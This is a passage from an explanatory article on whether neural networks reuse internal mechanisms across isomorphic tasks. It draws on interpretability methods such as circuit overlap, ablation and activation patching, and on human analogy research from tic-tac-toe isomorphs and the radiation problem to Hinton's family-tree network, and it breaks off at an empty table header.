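# Do neural networks reuse the same internal mechanism across tasks with the same structure?

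## What counts as the same task and the same mechanism

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers choose its layout and the training examples, and an automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it to improve its outputs. A single network may learn to perform thousands of tasks, but training doesn't produce a written description of how it performs them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out the internal steps by which a trained network turns an input into an output. Those steps are the network's mechanism for the task.

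Two tasks can share no words or symbols and still have the same structure, so that a solution to one translates into a solution to the other. A network that has learned both may use one mechanism for both or a separate mechanism for each, and correct answers alone do not show which. This raises the questions of whether networks reuse mechanisms across such tasks and whether reuse predicts transfer, which is a change in performance or behaviour on one task caused by training on another. Transfer matters to developers because they use a limited set of examples to train language models to refuse harmful requests, then rely on those refusals in languages and situations that the training left out. Results from one pair of tasks may not hold for another. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, cautions against assuming that a mechanism will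 or won't be reused in a new setting.

### Two games with one structure

Two tasks are isomorphic when a one-to-one matching of their elements preserves every relevant relation. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has a well-known isomorphic partner. In noughts and crosses, two players take turns to mark squares on a three-by-three grid, and whoever first gets three in a line wins. The partner game has no grid. The players take turns to pick numbers from 1 to 9, never the same number twice, and whoever first holds three numbers that sum to exactly 15 wins. It feels like mental arithmetic. A magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum, turns it into noughts and crosses:

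```
2  7  6
9  5  1
4  3  8
```

Each of the eight lines sums to 15. The match also requires that no three numbers off a line sum to 15. This holds because only eight triples of different numbers from 1 to 9 sum to 15, and the eight lines use them all. A player who holds 2 and 4 therefore threatens to win with 9, just as a player with the two left-hand corners threatens to win with the square between them. Each square lies on as many lines as its number has winning triples: four for the centre (5), three for each corner (the even numbers) and two for each side square (the other odd numbers).

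Surface similarity is likeness in words, symbols, objects or topic, while structural similarity is likeness in the relations among the elements, whatever the elements are. The two games have very little surface similarity, but their structural similarity is complete if we count only the relations that affect who wins. For example, 8 is larger than 7, while no square on the grid is larger than another, but size doesn't affect who wins, so we can ignore it when matching numbers to squares.

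Imagine two people, Ana and Ben, who never lose at either game. In the number game, Ana looks at each pair of numbers a player holds and subtracts its total from 15. Ben pictures the magic square, marks off each number as it is taken, and plays noughts and crosses. Ana has a separate procedure for each game, while Ben has one procedure and a translation. We might not be able to tell them apart from a record of their moves, but we might by coaching them. If a coach teaches them both a noughts-and-crosses opening that traps careless opponents, Ben can use it in the number game right away, while Ana has to discover it again.

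People don't necessarily use the same procedure for games with the same structure, and practice on one doesn't necessarily help with another. In *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms* (Zhang, Johnson and Wang, 1998), 90 students each played two of three versions of the game against a computer. The versions used the grid, the sum to 15, and coloured circles. Students played until they had drawn ten games in a row, which required choosing an even number, or its counterpart, on both of their first two moves. Those who started with the number version were the most likely to find only a fixed form of this strategy, repeating one sequence of moves with no sign of knowing that other even numbers would work. Of the six possible orders of play, numbers before colours led to the ten draws sooner, colours before the grid delayed them, and the other four made no significant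 difference. Zhang and colleagues attributed both effects to the form of the strategy that students carried over, but the shifts in strategy behind that explanation were not themselves statistically significant.

### The parts of a network

Transformers are the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe these running lists as the residual stream, a common channel that the other parts read from and write to. The parts sit in layers, one after another. Within a layer, attention heads move information between token positions, for instance from a name early in a sentence to the place where the next word is due. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on each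 position separately, through thousands of simple units called neurons. Both kinds of part write by addition:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

Weights are the numbers a network learns during training, and afterward they stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network's parts produce for a particular input. Ben's lasting knowledge of the magic square is like the weights, and his picture of the game in progress is like the activations.

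A component is any part that researchers can study on its own, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a single neuron. A circuit is a small set of components, with their connections, that accounts for a network's behaviour on a task. To find one, researchers typically score every component for its effect on the answer and keep the highest scorers. They then disrupt everything else and see how well the circuit copes alone. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, give a common measure of this, called faithfulness:

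faithfulness = (circuit alone − fully disrupted network) / (intact network − fully disrupted network)

Each term is a performance score, and a result of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole network. Circuits usually score lower. Barez and colleagues say that they typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour, so a circuit is best read as an approximate description.

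### Three claims under one name

Someone who reports "the same mechanism" in two tasks may mean that the network uses the same components for both. They may instead mean that it follows the same algorithm, the same sequence of steps, whichever components carry it out. Or they may mean that an internal state from one task can replace a state in the other and the network will still carry on correctly. Simple programs for the two games show that none of these guarantees the others.

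A computer with one processor and nine memory slots could use all of them to play either game. For the grid, the slots hold the squares in reading order and the program checks a list of lines. For the number game, slot 1 holds the number 1, slot 2 holds the number 2, and so on, and the program does Ana's sums. The two games use the same components but different algorithms. Copying the slots from one game into the other produces nonsense, because slot 1 holds the top left corner in the grid game, and that corner corresponds to the number 2.

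Ben's method could also run on two computers, one for each game, with one of them storing the nine squares in a scrambled order. Both games would then use the same algorithm, but the computers would share no components, and copying a state from one to the other would put the marks on the wrong squares.

In a final case, one computer finds the winning square from a list of lines and another finds the winning number by subtracting from 15, but each sends its choice to its own output unit in the same code. If someone copies the encoded choice from one computer to the other, the right move still comes out. The states are interchangeable at that point, even though the two computers share no parts and reached the choice by different steps.

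These cases are less clear-cut in trained networks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) notes that an attention head used in several tasks often produces a different output in each. In *Weight Patching* (2026), six instruction-following tasks had the same overall arrangement of stages, but their most important heads and neurons overlapped little. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts about objects in boxes. "The peach is in Box 1" and "Put the watch into Box 1" both link an object to a box, but CodeLlama-13B used nearly separate sets of heads to make the link in each case. The researchers also swapped activations between the circuits for the two kinds of sentence, one group of heads at a time. Of the four groups they tried, swapping the heads that link objects to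 boxes preserved the most accuracy.

### Overlap, ablation and patching

Overlap is the test for common components. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits have ten components each and share five, they contain fifteen distinct components in total, so their Jaccard index is 5/15, or 0.33. Some researchers, including Tang and colleagues, instead divide the number of shared components by the size of the smaller circuit, which gives 0.5 for the same pair.

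Whether an index of 0.33 is high depends on the size of the network. If each circuit is a random fraction p of all components, a given component is in both with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p². The ratio of these, p/(2 − p), is the overlap expected by chance. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, proved the general form for two different fractions, p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂), for ecologists who compare where species live. If each circuit has ten components, chance overlap is about 0.005 in a network of 1,000 components, which makes 0.33 striking, but about 0.33 in a network of 20.

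Circuits can be large enough to share many components by chance. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two circuits for a single sentence-completion task with 64.2 per cent of their components in common. One circuit contains 67.7 per cent of the network's components and the other 73.0 per cent, so random circuits of those sizes would have about 54 per cent in common. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by subtracting the chance overlap from the measured overlap and dividing by one minus the chance overlap, which would give about 0.22 here. The two circuits have only 4.1 per cent of their connections in common.

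Ablation means switching components off to see which behaviour suffers. Unlike overlap, it shows whether a task needs the components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, set a circuit's activations to zero and measured the drop in accuracy. Because damage of any kind tends to hurt a network, they compared this with the drop from switching off a random set of components outside the circuit, matched in number and type. To compare two tasks, researchers can ablate the circuit for one and measure accuracy on the other. A large drop shows that both tasks depend on the same parts, but every other task may depend on them too, which Li and Subramani found is common with whole heads and MLP blocks.

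How a network fails can be evidence about its algorithm. Suppose a network plays two games, and ablating one set of neurons stops it from blocking threats in both, but it still completes its own winning lines. A shared blocking step would explain this better than general damage would. The inference is indirect, because researchers first have to propose an algorithm and work out which failures it predicts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a way to judge whether two models implement the same high-level algorithm by comparing their internal representations, without first describing the algorithm.

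Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another, to test what that activity causes. Across tasks, it can test whether a state from one task works in place of the corresponding state in another. A researcher might record a network's activations in a number game where it holds 2 and 4, then insert them into a grid game where the correct move is on the right. If the states are interchangeable, the network should take the middle square on the left instead. The two states must call for different moves, because otherwise the network could make the correct move without using the inserted state.

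Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, ran a test of this kind on cyclic lists such as weekdays and months, with questions that asked a model to step forward or back by one or two places. They zeroed a small set of neurons during one task, filled the gap with the activity of the same neurons during another task, and measured how much of the lost performance came back:

restoration = (patched − ablated) / (intact − ablated)

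Each term is a margin, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the best wrong one. If the margin falls from 4 to 1 and patching brings it back to 3, restoration is two thirds. The control patched in activity from the same source task but with a different step, such as two forward where the question called for one back. In Qwen2.5-7B, activity with the right step restored 0.651 more of the lost margin than activity with the wrong step, although the median overlap between the tasks' circuits was only 0.122. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, yielded too few usable comparisons to confirm the result. Failed patching is harder to interpret, because the model may use different algorithms for the two tasks, or it may use the same one but store the state differently, like the computer with the scrambled grid.

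### Partial matches

Most pairs of real tasks are only partly isomorphic. Weekdays and months both form cycles, but seven items can't be matched one-to-one with twelve. Counting the bananas in a list of words and counting them in a picture share a question and an answer, but the network must find the bananas in different ways. Nikankin and colleagues studied five such pairs in three models that accept both text and images. On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18 per cent of their components. Swapping the components that handled the question, or those that produced the answer, between the two circuits reduced performance only slightly, but swapping those that processed the list or picture reduced it severely.

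A single task may also involve more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of the same task and found that a circuit from one variant often failed on another. For some pairs, each variant's circuit failed on the other variant, which suggests two mechanisms under one task name. No pair of arithmetic variants failed in both directions.

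## How people transfer a solution between problems with the same structure

Psychologists study whether people use the same procedure on different problems mainly by measuring transfer, because they can't disable a few of a person's brain cells and see which problems become harder for that person. They teach people to solve one problem, give them another with the same structure, and count how many apply the first solution to the second problem. The count depends heavily on whether people are told that the first problem is relevant.

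### The general and the tumour

The best-known test uses the radiation problem, a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has a patient with a stomach tumour and can't operate. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet. Of Duncker's 42 participants, 2 found it, both with prompting.

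Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, wrote a military story to match the medical problem. A general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. His whole army could take it, but a large force would set off the mines on the roads. So he divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road, and they reach the fortress together. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays and the general to the doctor. The match is incomplete, because the story mentions many roads to the fortress and the medical problem mentions no routes to the tumour.

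In one experiment, students worked from booklets, could reread the story and knew that it might help. Of these students, 76 per cent thought of using converging rays, compared with 8 per cent of those who had read no story. A third group read a version in which the general divides his army in the same way, but to stage a parade rather than to overcome an enemy. This version kept the fortress, the roads and the manoeuvre, yet the rate fell to 49 per cent. Because the two stories shared so much surface detail, the drop suggests that students used the relations in the problem as well as the solution. Still, about half of the parade readers succeeded, so people can sometimes take a solution from a story without matching the rest of it.

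Gick and Holyoak then hid the story's relevance by having students memorise three stories, with the general's in the middle, for what looked like a memory test. The students then tried the radiation problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 found the converging-rays solution. Of the 15 who got no hint, 3 found it, though 2 of those gave only partial answers and said they hadn't considered using the stories. The two groups had recalled the general's story about equally well. In a further experiment, students memorised only that story, tried the problem, and then received the hint.

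| What students had read | Hint? | Proposed converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | No | 8% of 50 |
| The general's story, open to rereading | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| Three memorised stories | No | 20% of 15 |
| Three memorised stories | Yes | 92% of 12 |
| The general's story alone, memorised | No | 41% of 17 |
| The same 17 students, by the end | Yes | 76% of 17 |

Another group spent ten minutes on the radiation problem before reading the general's story, but they were no more likely to notice the connection. The exact percentages deserve little weight because some of these groups were very small and every experiment used the same target problem. The effect of the hint is better supported, since Bauernschmidt replicated it in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

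### Comparing two stories first

People may fail to think of a solution they remember because they have stored it too closely tied to the details of its story, such as generals and fortresses. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tested ways to weaken this tie. When students read a single story, it helped little to have them summarise it or to give them a statement or diagram of the underlying principle. Students did better when they read two stories, such as the general's and one about a firefighter who puts out an oil-well fire with many small hoses, and described how the two were alike. Many arrived at a schema, a general description without the particulars. Here the schema was to send several weak forces by different routes when one strong force would do damage on its way to the target. The better a student's schema, the more likely the student was to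 solve the radiation problem.

Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), who extended this work, report that two stories produced more transfer than one, both before and after the hint. The statements and diagrams that had helped little with one story also became useful with two. FORRT lists one replication of *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, a 2023 study in which a statement of the principle again improved transfer from two stories.

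The number of examples people see doesn't fully explain how well they transfer a solution. In *Learning and Transfer* (2003), Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson taught negotiation strategies to novices. Those who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same two cases separately. Both groups had the same material, so comparing the cases must have added something.

### Versions of the Tower of Hanoi

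The general's story and the radiation problem match only in part, but the Tower of Hanoi has isomorphs, which are other puzzles with exactly the same structure. In the three-disc version, discs of different sizes sit on three pegs, and the player moves them one at a time to reach a target arrangement, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Each disc can be on any of the three pegs, and the rule fixes the order of discs that share a peg, so there are 3³ = 27 arrangements.

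In *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (1985), Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon gave people versions of the three-disc Tower of Hanoi that keep all 27 arrangements and every legal move between them. Several involve three monsters and three crystal globes, both in three sizes. In the "move" versions the monsters pass globes to one another, so the globes stand for discs and the monsters for pegs. In the "change" versions each monster keeps its own globe and shrinks or expands it, so the monsters stand for discs and the three globe sizes for pegs.

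Some versions of the puzzle took people 16 times as long to solve, on average, as others. Every version has 27 positions to search, so the number of positions can't explain the difference. Kotovsky and colleagues traced it to the effort of learning and applying the rules. To check a move in a change version, a person has to compare monsters and globes of several sizes in their head, which leaves little memory for planning. People tended to make little progress until they could plan two moves ahead, and then finished quickly. A large gap in performance between isomorphic tasks is therefore weak evidence of separate procedures, since the same procedure may be harder to carry out on one version than another.

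Practice on one puzzle sometimes helps people solve another with the same or a similar structure. Gick and Holyoak's 1980 paper cites Hayes and Simon, who found that solving one version of the Tower of Hanoi helped people solve another. It also cites Reed, Ernst and Banerji, who found no benefit between two river-crossing puzzles that matched less closely, unless they told people which elements corresponded.

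### Structure-mapping theory

*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) proposed rules for how people work out such correspondences. The theory starts from a familiar domain, the base, and a less familiar one, the target. It separates attributes, which describe one object, from relations, which connect two or more. YELLOW(sun) is an attribute and ATTRACTS(sun, planet) is a relation. A higher-order relation connects statements, as when CAUSE links the sun's attraction to the planet's orbit.

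According to Gentner, an analogy discards attributes and keeps relations. A battery is like a reservoir because both store and release energy, whether or not either is cylindrical. Likewise, 3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4, and equally as 200 is to 400, even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. As evidence, Gentner cites experiments in which people explained in writing what comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" meant to them. They wrote mostly about relations, and they gave the highest ratings to the comparisons for which they had written the most about relations.

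*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) breaks the theory down into four requirements, including one-to-one matching and parallel connectivity. One-to-one matching means that each element has at most one partner in the other domain. Parallel connectivity means that when two relations match, the things they relate must match in the same order. If ATTRACTS(sun, planet) matches ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron), the sun must match the nucleus and the planet must match the electron.

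A plausible match can conflict with these two requirements, as it does in the general's story. Mines threaten to destroy the army, and rays threaten to destroy healthy tissue. Pairing the two threats would make the army correspond to the tissue, but it corresponds to the rays in the rest of the analogy. The army can't correspond to both, so a reasoner must either drop one pairing or describe the threats more abstractly, for instance as reasons why a direct attack is impossible.

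Systematicity, the third requirement, is a preference for relations that belong to a connected system. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet. People who hear that an atom is like the solar system conclude that the nucleus is more massive than the electron, but not that it is hotter. Gentner argues that this is because mass, attraction, distance and orbit are connected, so a change in one affects the others, while temperature is not part of that system.

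The last requirement is that an analogy should yield candidate inferences. When a statement in the base belongs to the matched system but has no counterpart in the target, the reasoner carries it over to the target as a guess. The reasoner judges afterwards whether the guess is true.

### The Structure-Mapping Engine on the solar system and the atom

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a program. Its input is a pair of descriptions in logical notation. A cut-down version of the solar-system analogy is enough to follow its steps:

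```
Solar system
  ATTRACTS(sun, planet)
  MORE-MASSIVE(sun, planet)
  HOTTER(sun, planet)
  YELLOW(sun)
  CAUSE( AND( ATTRACTS(sun, planet),
              MORE-MASSIVE(sun, planet) ),
         REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun) )

Atom
  ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron)
  ATTRACTS(electron, nucleus)
  MORE-MASSIVE(nucleus, electron)
```

The program begins by pairing statements that use the same relation. The sun's attraction could match either of the two attractions in the atom, and the two statements about mass match each other, which makes three possible pairs. The program finds no match for HOTTER, YELLOW or CAUSE.

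Each match then determines which objects the program must pair. If it matches the sun's attraction of the planet with the nucleus's attraction of the electron, it must pair the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. The match on mass requires the same pairs. If it instead matches the sun's attraction of the planet with the electron's attraction of the nucleus, it must pair the sun with the electron and the planet with the nucleus. Each object can have only one partner, so the program builds two alternative mappings, one with two matched relations and the other with one.

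The program then generates candidate inferences. The CAUSE statement contains matched statements but has no counterpart in the atom, so the program copies it to the atom and substitutes the atom's objects. Under the first mapping, this yields the new claim that the electron revolves around the nucleus. Under the second, it yields two false claims, that the electron is more massive than the nucleus and that the nucleus revolves around the electron. HOTTER contains no matched statement, so the program doesn't copy it under either mapping.

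Finally, the program scores each mapping by adding up the evidence for its matches. The first mapping scores higher, with two matched relations to the other's one. Matches that sit inside a larger matched relation score extra, which builds in the preference for connected systems. The inference from the first mapping reproduces Rutherford's picture of the atom, which physicists later replaced with a model without planet-like orbits.

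Finding a match depends largely on how the two systems are described, and people usually write those descriptions. If someone had described the atom with PULLS where the solar system has ATTRACTS, this simple version would have missed the match.

### Finding an analogue and using it

The engine is given both domains, but a student who faces the radiation problem must first recall the story of the general. Psychologists call this step retrieval, and they call the matching that follows it mapping. Gentner argued that the two steps favour different kinds of similarity. If an earlier case shares both objects and relations with the new problem, either can bring it to mind. An analogy from a distant field shares only relations, so people are less likely to notice it. Once they do, it may teach them more, because the two cases have little in common apart from the principle.

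Experiments can separate recalling an old story from judging how well it supports an inference. People read a set of stories, then read a new set some days later and write down any old story that comes to mind. They recall old stories much more readily when the characters and objects are similar than when the plots are. Yet the same people judge a similar plot to be the better basis for an inference. Shared structure does still help recall to some extent.

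The hint in the 1980 experiments fits this account, since it named neither the story nor the correspondences, yet most students solved the problem with it. Gick and Holyoak also considered another explanation: students may have stored the general's story in too much detail to match a medical problem, because a memory test rewards attention to exact wording. The hint may then have prompted them to think about the story more abstractly. If so, part of the failure happened when they learned the story, before they tried to retrieve it. The benefit of comparing two stories also supports this explanation, because comparison changes what people store.

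### Rival accounts

Holyoak and Thagard's program ACME (1989) treats mapping as a compromise between competing constraints. It creates a unit for every possible pairing, such as army with rays or army with tissue. Units for compatible pairings excite each other, while units for rival pairings inhibit each other, and activity spreads through the network until it settles. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) names three influences on the outcome: structural consistency, similarity of meaning, and the reasoner's purposes.

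*LISA* (Hummel and Holyoak, 1996) moved further away from explicit symbols. The model represents each object and each role as a pattern of activity over many small units of meaning. To record that the army is the attacker and the fortress the target, the units for "army" and "attacker" fire together, and those for "fortress" and "target" fire together at a different moment. This activity spreads to the other problem wherever meanings overlap. Connections then strengthen between elements that are active at the same time, and these learned connections are the mapping. According to a grant summary on Grantome, the model was meant to combine the strengths of symbolic programs, which handle structure well but match particular cases inflexibly, with those of networks of simple units, which match cases flexibly but handle structure poorly. LISA learns its mappings, but Hummel and Holyoak still chose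 the units of meaning by hand.

The accounts disagree about what counts as a match. For example, the general captures the fortress, while the doctor destroys the tumour. In Gentner's theory, matching relations must be identical, so someone has to break "capture" and "destroy" down to a shared component such as "overcome". In ACME, similarity of meaning supports the match directly, and in LISA the two words already share units.

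The theories also differ on the role of goals. For Gentner, structure alone generates the candidate mappings, and the reasoner then considers whether they are useful or true. In ACME, the reasoner's goals help to choose the mapping. The Structure-Mapping Engine requires one-to-one matching, while ACME strongly favors it but can allow exceptions. LISA can process only a few roles and their fillers at once, so it predicts that the order in which someone thinks about the parts of a problem can change the resulting mapping.

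All three accounts give weight to consistent structure, so a correct transfer from the general's problem to the doctor's doesn't favour any of them. It is easier to tell the accounts apart using errors and borderline cases, such as relations that are similar but not identical, or a mapping that shifts with the reasoner's goals.

### Two expectations for any learner

The experiments on people suggest two tests for any learner that has encountered problems with the same structure, and a learner can pass one and fail the other.

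One question is whether people use a shared procedure for both problems. If they do, a change to the procedure on one problem should also appear on the other, as when Ben learns a new opening in noughts and crosses and immediately uses it in the number game. Success after a hint is weaker evidence of a shared procedure. A student who solves the radiation problem only after being reminded of the story about the general may already have had a general method, or may have worked out the correspondence on the spot.

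The second question is whether people recall the procedure in a new situation. To test this, researchers can keep a problem's structure the same and change its words and objects. If people have the procedure but fail to recall it, their success without a hint should fall as the words and objects become less familiar, while their success with a hint should fall much less. Four in five of the students who memorised three stories failed without a hint, and a researcher who tested only that group might have concluded that the general's story had taught them nothing they could use elsewhere. With a neural network, the hint can be a sentence in the prompt. Researchers can also patch in activations from a familiar version of the task and see whether the network then solves the unfamiliar one.

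## Two family trees with the same structure

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a small neural network on two isomorphic tasks, answering questions about who is related to whom in an English family and in an Italian one. Each family has twelve people, and the two trees match person for person ("=" means "married to"):

| Place in the tree | English | Italian |
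|---|---|---|
| First grandparents | Christopher = Penelope | Roberto = Maria |
| Second grandparents | Andrew = Christine | Pierro = Francesca |
| Child of the first couple, with spouse | Arthur = Margaret | Emilio = Gina |
| Children of both couples, married to each other | Victoria = James | Lucia = Marco |
| Child of the second couple, with spouse | Jennifer = Charles | Angela = Tomaso |
| Children of the middle marriage | Colin, Charlotte | Alfonso, Sophia |

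The network receives a person and a relation, such as Colin and "mother", and has to produce the relative, here Victoria. There are twelve relations: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. Each family has 52 answerable questions, so there are 104 in all. A few questions have two right answers. For example, Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer.

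```
24 people     →  6 units ┐
                         ├→  12 units  →  6 units  →  24 people
12 relations  →  6 units ┘
```

Each person has their own input unit, which is on when the question is about that person. The input doesn't make Colin more similar to Charlotte than to Sophia, so any similarity between people inside the network has to come from the facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 facts and withheld four. Backpropagation, the training method, calculates how much each weight contributed to the errors and changes it slightly to reduce them. After 1,500 passes through the 100 facts, the network got all of them right.

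### What the hidden units encoded

Hinton then examined the six units that receive the first person's name. One of them mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The training facts never mention generations or branches. None of the six units encoded sex, probably because every relation word already fixes the sex of the answer.

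Most of the six units ignored nationality, so Victoria and Lucia produced very similar patterns. The two families therefore share components, in the sense used earlier. Six on-off units can form 64 patterns, enough to give all 24 people unrelated ones, so the similarity between counterparts wasn't just due to a shortage of patterns.

Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights. One run got all four withheld questions right and the other got three. In each of the four test cases Hinton shows, the network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family. That small error is good evidence that the network uses some of the same steps to answer questions about both families.

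The correct answers are weaker evidence, because the network could have worked them out from other facts about the same family. If Colin is Victoria's son and James is her husband, then Colin is James's son, and no Italian facts are needed. Hinton doesn't report training a network on the English family alone, which would have shown how much the Italian facts helped. The test was also small, with only four questions. The network generalised poorly when many facts were missing. Paccanaro and Hinton's *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding* describes a later method that does better on the same task.

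### When sharing begins

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out how soon a simple network learns different regularities. Their networks are linear, which means that each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The training data for such a network breaks down into patterns, each of which links some items to some properties with a strength s. The time it takes to learn a pattern is about

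t = (τ / s) × ln(s / ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the tiny strength from which the pattern starts. With τ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 takes about 1.5 units of time and one of strength 2 takes about 2.6. In data about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, the difference between animals and plants is stronger than the difference between bird and fish, so the network learns it first.

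In *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland (2017) applied Saxe and colleagues' kind of analysis to analogy. They began with a pair of tasks much smaller than the family trees. In each task, a network was given a letter and had to name the letters that can come before it. In the English version, R can follow P or D, and L can follow P or S. In the Greek version, ρ can follow π or δ, and λ can follow π or σ. The two tasks share no inputs or outputs.

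The network first learned how often each output is correct overall, then which alphabet goes with which, and finally the differences within each alphabet. Sharing began as it started to learn those differences. For R, the correct outputs are 1 for P, 1 for D and 0 for S. At this stage the network produces 1, 0.5 and 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Suppose training raises D to 0.6 and lowers S to 0.4, and the same change also moves the Greek outputs, δ from 0 to 0.1 and σ from 0 to −0.1. The error falls to 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.34, so the shared change is an improvement even though it adds error in the Greek outputs. It arises easily because some hidden units happen to respond alike to R and ρ from the start, and training then adjusts their connections to both alphabets in the same direction.

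Later in training, the leak prevents an exact answer, so a linear network has to remove it and loses the shared structure as well. Lampinen and colleagues also trained a network with a final nonlinear step that turned negative outputs into zeros. This network could keep the shared pattern and push the wrong alphabet's outputs to zero or below, so that the last step set them all to zero. About 75 per cent of its runs ended with shared structure, but even in this tiny task the rest found another solution.

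### A controlled version

The family trees come in one size. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, replaced them with random structures that they could enlarge, thin out or damage. They split a set of entities into two equal groups. In the first group they gave every ordered pair of entities a random relation label, with no repeats among the pairs that start from the same entity. They then copied the labels to the second group through a bijection F, a one-to-one matching that leaves no entity out:

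r(F(x), F(y)) = r(x, y)

The training data contains three kinds of facts:

- An atomic fact gives an entity, a relation and the entity it leads to.
- A compositional fact gives an entity, two relations in a row, and the entity reached by following both. "Christopher, daughter, son, Colin" would be one in the English family.
- An analogical fact gives an entity from the first group, a special token f, and the entity's counterpart in the second group. "Christopher, f, Roberto" would be one.

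Minegishi and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with one attention head and tested it on held-out compositional and analogical facts. The model first learned the training facts, then began to complete unseen compositions, and only later began to name unseen counterparts.

The test of analogy is very small. The default setting has 20 entities in two groups of ten, which gives ten analogical facts, and holding out 10 per cent of them leaves one to test. A single run can therefore score only 0 or 100 per cent, and an average over the three runs rests on three answers. Minegishi and colleagues also report the probability that the model gives to the right answer, which is a finer measure. They found that analogy also emerged with 100 entities in two groups, where holding out the same percentage would leave five facts to test.

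Hinton's withheld questions each stay within one family, whereas this test's analogical facts require the network to translate between the two, like asking Ben which square stands for the number 2. A network might translate perfectly and still use separate steps to answer relation questions in the two groups.

### How one addition can carry an entity to its counterpart

A transformer first converts each token into a learned list of numbers called its embedding, which we can picture as a point in space. Minegishi and colleagues propose that analogy requires the embeddings of the two groups to line up, and the network to then add the same vector to any entity to get its counterpart.

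They measured the first part with Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between related points:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the embedding of entity i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise. Take two entities, a and b, with counterparts a′ and b′, and embeddings of only two numbers each. Counting each pair once gives:

| Arrangement | a | a′ | b | b′ | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
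| Scattered | (0, 0) | (3, 4) | (2, 0) | (2, 3) | 25 + 9 = 34 |
| Lined up | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Close, but not lined up | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | 2 + 2 = 4 |

In the second arrangement, the step from each entity to its counterpart is (1, 1). If the token f also has the embedding (1, 1), then a + f = a′ and b + f = b′. A transformer is well suited to computing this sum, because the attention head copies information about the entity to the position of f, and the residual stream adds it to what is already there. The total matches the embedding of the counterpart, so the model can give the counterpart as its answer.

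The third arrangement has the same low energy, but the step from a to its counterpart is (1, 1) and the step from b to its counterpart is (−1, −1), so no single f works for both. Because low energy alone can't show that the network uses addition, Minegishi and colleagues also measured whether f points in the same direction as the step from an entity to its counterpart. They represented the counterpart by the vector the model uses to score it as a possible answer. The match in direction improved together with the model's analogical answers. Before that, the energy had already fallen substantially, and attention from f to the entity had tended to rise.

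This timing fits the proposed mechanism, but the evidence is mostly correlational, as Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest activation patching as a stronger test. Energy also depends on the overall size of the embeddings, so halving every number in the scattered arrangement would cut its energy from 34 to 8.5 without lining anything up.

Similar signs appeared in Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google, although there the energy fell from layer to layer within a single prompt. The prompt stated that entity 1 has relation a to entity 2 and relation b to entity 3, and that entity 6 has relation a to entity 4 and relation b to entity 7. It then matched 1 with 6 and asked which entity matches 3. The smallest model gave the right answer, 7, a probability of 0.74. When Minegishi and colleagues removed the letter and brackets that marked each number as an entity, the probability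 fell to 0.09, although the problem had the same structure.

### What prevents analogy

The small transformer often learned its training facts and never acquired the analogy. Minegishi and colleagues varied the data and the training one factor at a time:

| Change | Effect on analogy |
|---|---|
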